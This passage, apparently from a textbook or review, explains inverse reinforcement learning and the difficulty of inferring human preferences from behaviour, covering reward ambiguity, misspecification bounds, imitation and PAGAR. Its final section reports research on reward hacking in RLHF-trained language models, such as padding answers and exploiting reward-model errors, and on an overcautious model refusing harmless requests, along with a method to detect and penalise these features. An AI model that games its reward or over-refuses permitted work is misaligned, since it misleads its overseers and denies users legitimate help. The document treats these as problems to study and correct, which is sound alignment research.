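Even rough outside knowledge can narrow that interval. In the firm's case, a scrap value of x implies an entry cost of 0.95x − 0.5. If the economist knows only that used equipment sells for between 5 and 15, the entry cost lies between 4.25 and 13.75, and a 10 per cent subsidy is worth between 0.43 and 1.38. Each value in that range is a known addition to the firm's payoff, so its effect on the firm is identified. The economist can also rule out the prediction that the subsidy discourages entry, which would require a scrap value below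 0.53.

Such a range still depends on the assumed discount factor and Gumbel shocks. Economists usually choose the Gumbel distribution for convenience, and Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, warn that predictions can be particularly sensitive to it. They compute the smallest and largest predictions across shock distributions that lie within a given distance of the assumed one and still let the model match the observed choices. A modeller can report these limits beside the main estimate to show how much the prediction depends on the shape of the shock distribution.

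## Learning what people want from what they do

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, and one approach is to infer this from people's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this use from imitation, where the reward only has to help the learner copy the demonstrator. When the goal is to learn someone's preferences, the reward itself has to be correct.

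Suppose a city wants a program to plan its bus network and has records of its planners' past timetables. A program that copied the planners would stay close to those timetables, while one that optimised a recovered reward could compare millions of timetables and pick the highest-scoring one, which might be unlike any on record. If the planners always kept a night bus to the hospital, the recovered reward might give that bus no value of its own, and the program might cut it to save money. Optimisation can therefore lead to situations that nobody demonstrated, even if the city stays the same.

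### A reward and its negative

A strong chess player presumably wants to win and is good at choosing moves. But someone who wanted to lose and always chose the worst move for that aim would play the same games. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general and that watching the demonstrator in more environments cannot always resolve it.

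Armstrong and Mindermann describe a demonstrator by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The negative planner, −p, does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the negative pair fits whenever the original pair does.

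In the corridor with three buttons, the demonstrator was soft-optimal at temperature 1 for rooms worth 2, 1 and 0. Values of −2, −1 and 0 at a temperature of −1 give the same choice probabilities, because the two minus signs cancel in the exponent. Both sets of values have a held-out log-likelihood of −0.832, and they still predict the same choices after someone closes a room or swaps the wires. A machine that maximised the second set of values would choose room C, the worst of the three.

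Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy exactly, so better prediction would not help. They also prove that every reward fits every policy under some planner, since one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Whatever a machine does without knowing the reward, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if it must choose between two rooms, each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. Choosing by coin toss limits the loss to 1, and no other policy does better.

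A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If the intended pair takes a million bits, its negative takes barely more, because the program only has to add two minus signs. Some useless pairs are about as short as any fitting pair can be. One consists of the planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero. Another consists of a planner that looks only one step ahead and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A short program can build either of these from any pair that fits, by working out the policy and repackaging it. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the intended pair a one-character name.)

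They also argue, less conclusively, that the intended pair is much longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence people's offers more for chocolate than for wine. But if human behaviour really comes from a planner and a reward, even a long description of them might be the shortest way to reproduce it, as the laws of physics may be the shortest explanation of what physicists observe. Even then, a preference for short programs would hardly separate the intended pair from its negative.

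### Testing assumptions about rationality

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that with a few of them, the rest could be learned from data.

An observer can test some assumptions about how people choose. If the person in the corridor is soft-optimal, closing room A should leave the ratio of B choices to C choices unchanged. A change in that ratio would count equally against the soft-optimal model and the negative pair, because both make the same prediction.

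The commuter from the earlier example raises the same difficulty. If the commuter switches to the faster road after learning the travel times, we conclude that they wanted to get home quickly, because we assume that information helps people get what they want. Someone who wanted a long journey but consistently chose actions that worked against their goal would switch too. Asking the commuter does not avoid the problem, because answering is also an action, and interpreting it requires the same kind of assumption about how they choose what to do.

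A little outside knowledge can help the observer choose between explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. Suppose that people prefer more money to less, and that the same planner is behind all of a person's decisions. Watching someone take ten pounds instead of five then rules out the negative planner, and with it the negative reward in every other task. Further tasks with known rewards could reveal particular biases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite two results on learning from biased people. Rohin Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a learner who knows the type of bias can sometimes infer more from a biased demonstrator than from an optimal one. This is plausible, since a person who always picks the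 best room doesn't reveal which of the other two they prefer.

The reply therefore works for many ordinary purposes, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main point still holds, because the assumption about money does not come from the observed behaviour. The reply is also weakest where people most need an answer. Nearly everyone would agree that the chess player wants to win, but they might disagree about whether someone who never saves for a pension is irrational or just cares little about old age. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's explanations of the same behaviour differed between cultures. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

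### How much a wrong model of people matters

No model of human choice will be exact, so designers need to know how far a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error as the KL divergence between a person's real choice probabilities and the ones the learner assumes. They measure the reward's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

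In the worst case, a learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even if its model of how they choose is almost exactly right. When actions are continuous, such a person exists for any assumed model and any set of recordings. Their choice probabilities can be as close to the model's as one likes, and the squared error in the learned reward is still more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 makes high numbers better, and a weight near 0 makes low numbers better. The learner records a single choice, the number 1, and wrongly infers a weight near 1. The person's weight is near 0, but a strange bias makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around the recorded choice. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, and the KL divergence is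 only about 0.01.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the recorded actions exactly. A longer record would also correct the mistake, since nearly all of this person's other choices would fall outside the interval.

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that, as the reward weights change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. On average, the error then satisfies

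squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL

where KL is the model's average divergence over the states that the person visits, at the true weights. With unlimited recordings, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The inferred weights maximise the assumed model's log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, they beat the true weights by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two.
2. No model can have a higher average log-likelihood than the person's own choice probabilities.
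3. The inferred weights therefore beat the true ones by at most the gap between the person's own probabilities and the assumed model at the true weights. This gap is the KL divergence.

Whether the bound is useful depends on the value of c. Take the driver who chooses once between an open road and a slow one, with a single weight on the open road. If the weight must lie between −1 and 1, c is 0.197, so a KL of 0.01 allows a squared error of about 0.1, or an error of about 0.3 in the weight. If the weight can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, c is only 0.000045, and the bound on the squared error is 440, which is more than the largest possible squared error of 400. If the reward also includes daylight, which is the same on both roads, there is no curvature in the direction of the daylight weight, and the assumption fails.

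Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks where every weight matters. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 by 3 grid in which going up from the centre is best when a weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the KL divergence that particular biases cause, such as misunderstanding the dynamics or giving too little weight to the future. These bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but they can be very loose. With five actions and rewards of up to 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a bound of 500.

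The experiments were more encouraging, because small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward in all of them. In three grids, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3, with lava on the way, or settle for a nearer square worth 1. Some of these people underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engine power or had not finished training.

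Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers cloned the players' combined behaviour and treated the clone as the true human policy. They then tried several assumed models that mixed the clone with near-optimal play in different proportions. The larger the clone's share, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

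These tests are limited because the learner had to infer only one number each time, from 32 or 64 candidates. The mixtures also moved directly from near-optimal play towards the true policy, whereas a real model of people could be wrong in many other ways.

### When small mistakes lead to large errors

Skalse and Abate (2023) are less optimistic. They study which mistakes a learner can make about the demonstrator and still be guaranteed to recover a reward with the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is always optimal has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

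A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, where better actions are exponentially more likely, can tolerate many more mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove that it finds the right optimal policies as long as the person gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often. For example, suppose someone in the corridor chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. The learner wrongly ranks C above B but still ranks A first. It gets the order of all policies right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though the temperature can differ from the one assumed.

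Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper replaces this pass-or-fail test with the STARC distance between the recovered and true rewards. They show that a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy learner is guaranteed to recover a reward within a distance ε of the true one if and only if, for every possible true reward, the person acts exactly as the learner's model predicts for some reward within ε of it. For example, someone who overrates room B by 0.1 acts like a soft-optimal person with values of 2, 1.1 and 0, and the learner recovers those values. The condition covers every possible bias, but checking it requires knowing how people with different true rewards would behave.

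Small errors in the observed policy can violate this condition because, as they showed earlier, nearly opposite rewards can produce nearly identical policies. Excluding very small rewards, which all lead to almost random choices, does not solve the problem, because a large shaping term can make a reward large without affecting choices.

A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause large errors. Suppose a hiker can walk straight to a hut or go over a summit on the way. Take any reward for this trip, and make a second one by adding 900 for reaching the summit and subtracting 1,000 for the next step. If hikers use γ = 0.9, the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so hikers with either reward behave identically. If the learner assumes γ = 0.91, the changes add up to −10, and the two rewards may favour different routes under that assumption. But because both hikers behave the same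 way, the learner has to infer the same reward for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

If 900 and 1,000 are replaced with larger numbers, any error in the discount factor, however small, causes the same problem. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward's STARC distance from the true reward can reach about 0.5, which is typical of unrelated rewards, unless actions have no effect on the next state. They prove a similar result for any error in the assumed dynamics, where the learner cannot distinguish rewards that differ by S′-redistribution.

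### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues find that a slightly wrong discount factor causes a small error in the reward, while Skalse and Abate find that it can cause a large one. The results differ mainly because the two analyses allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the recordings determine the weights, and in their grids only the value of the goal is unknown, so a learner there cannot add 900 to the reward for one step and subtract 1,000 from the next. Skalse and Abate allow any reward unless there are grounds to restrict the set.

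The two analyses also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which can be small between opposite rewards, and do not establish when log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their own analysis is a worst case. In it, a model fails if the learner confuses a single pair of rewards, even if no real person would have either of them.

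A designer who knows the form of the reward and has only a few weights to estimate can therefore expect a better model of people to give a better reward. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, a wrong discount factor does not change the optimal policies. A large neural network can represent terms like those in the hiker example, so a designer who uses one needs another reason to expect the recovered reward to be close to the true one.

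### The case for copying people

A program that copies people need not choose between a reward and its negative, because both explanations produce the same behaviour. Paul Christiano argues for copying in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital post that compares Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with his own proposal. In both, one program learns to distinguish the human's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is trained to make the two hard to tell apart. Christiano prefers to call Abbeel and Ng's "reward function" a classifier, because it need not match what the person wants.

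Copying can also limit the damage from errors. A program that maximises a flawed reward searches for whatever scores highest, including situations whose scores are too high. A program that copies people may still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but it does not search for such situations.

The obvious drawback of imitation is that the learner cannot outperform the expert. Christiano accepts that this is true of Abbeel and Ng's method, and that it also reproduces every quirk that a weighted sum of features can detect. However, experts could use AI tools while they demonstrate, which might let them perform far better than an unaided person. Christiano suspects that this approach can make full use of AI's abilities but calls it an open question. The tools would have to be trustworthy, because the learner would copy any of their mistakes that the expert failed to catch.

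Christiano thinks the main drawback of imitation is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving their goal in another way. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may learn that any player who collects a star is human. The learner then tries to collect stars and scores few points, although it could have matched the person's score in another way.

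To fix this, Christiano proposes that the person find out which behavior lets the classifier identify them and stop doing it, in this case by ignoring the stars. The classifier then trains again on the new demonstrations. This is harder if people and machines play in very different ways, though the person could demonstrate by directing an AI player from point to point. The remedy also relies on the person knowing the goal, since they have to judge that the stars don't matter.

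### Training against a set of rewards

Another option is to keep many rewards that fit the demonstrations and train a policy that does well under all of them. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward can agree with the data but still misrepresent the task. They call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A task-aligned reward does not have to be the demonstrator's own.

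Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR) keeps every reward under which the demonstrator comes within a set margin of the best possible return. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the policy's largest shortfall from the best possible return under any reward in the set. During training, the program searches for the reward that gives the protagonist policy the largest regret. A second policy, the antagonist, estimates the best possible return under that reward, and the protagonist learns to reduce the gap.

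Suppose two rewards for a delivery robot fit the data with a margin of 1. The first mostly rewards speed, and the second also rewards care.

| Policy | Return under the first reward | Return under the second reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Fastest | 10 | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Most careful | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Balanced | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

A method that settled on the first reward would choose the fastest policy, which does very badly if the second reward is right. PAGAR chooses the balanced policy, which beats the demonstrator under both rewards. Abbeel and Ng's method would aim only to match the demonstrator.

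Zhou and Li also prove that a policy is acceptable if it ranks high enough under every reward in a set that contains at least one task-aligned reward. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 policies are acceptable. The task-aligned reward ranks those 20 at the top, so any policy that ranks in the top 19 under every reward in the set must be one of them. The guarantee holds even if no one knows which reward is task-aligned.

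The margin is the method's weak point. If it is too small, the set may contain no task-aligned reward, and if it is too large, there may be no policy that does well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting its size according to the results. They report that PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and after transfer to new environments.

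PAGAR does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. It normally excludes the negative of the true reward because the demonstrator would do badly under it. But this assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task, and behaviour alone cannot justify that kind of normative assumption.

### Inferring the reward behind a language model

The demonstrator can also be a machine. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may pad its answers if longer ones score better.

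Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to recover the reward from the trained model's responses. They assume that training raised the probability of each response exponentially with its reward, which gives

reward = β log( π_E / π₀ ) + a constant for each prompt

Here π_E is the trained model's probability for the response, π₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the scale. A separate network learns to score one response from the trained model above four from the starting model.

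Two difficulties in learning from people are smaller here. The method treats a whole response as a single action, so there are no later steps for potential shaping to affect. The planner is a known training procedure instead of a human mind. However, the formula assumes the procedure found the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for all five, but its detailed results do not support this. Beigi and colleagues then compared ways of recreating the trained model from the starting one. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to favour the trained model's responses over the starting model's, without a separate reward network. GPT-4 compared each recreated model with the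 trained one, so a win rate of 50 per cent means GPT-4 had no overall preference.

| Method | Win rate against the trained model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 2.15 |
| Imitation of the trained model's responses | 38.5% | 3.78 |
| Training on the recovered reward | 48.1% | 4.41 |
| DPO | 49.6% | 4.52 |
| Trained model | 50.0% | 4.55 |

DPO had a slightly higher win rate than training on the recovered reward, but the difference may be due to chance, since similar comparisons in the paper have a margin of error of about two points. Someone who only wants a copy of the trained model has no reason to recover a reward first.

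However, DPO does not produce a separate reward that researchers can inspect. Beigi and colleagues split their recovered reward into a sum of features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of hacking. In a model that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. They then retrained models with a penalty on the hacking features. In an overly cautious model, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

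Beigi and colleagues claim to recover a reward that explains how training changed the model's behaviour, not the exact reward used in training. The recovered reward describes what the model learned to pursue, which may differ from what people wanted, so someone still has to decide which features count as hacking. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of a known type of hacking to find the features responsible, so it may miss types that nobody has noticed.
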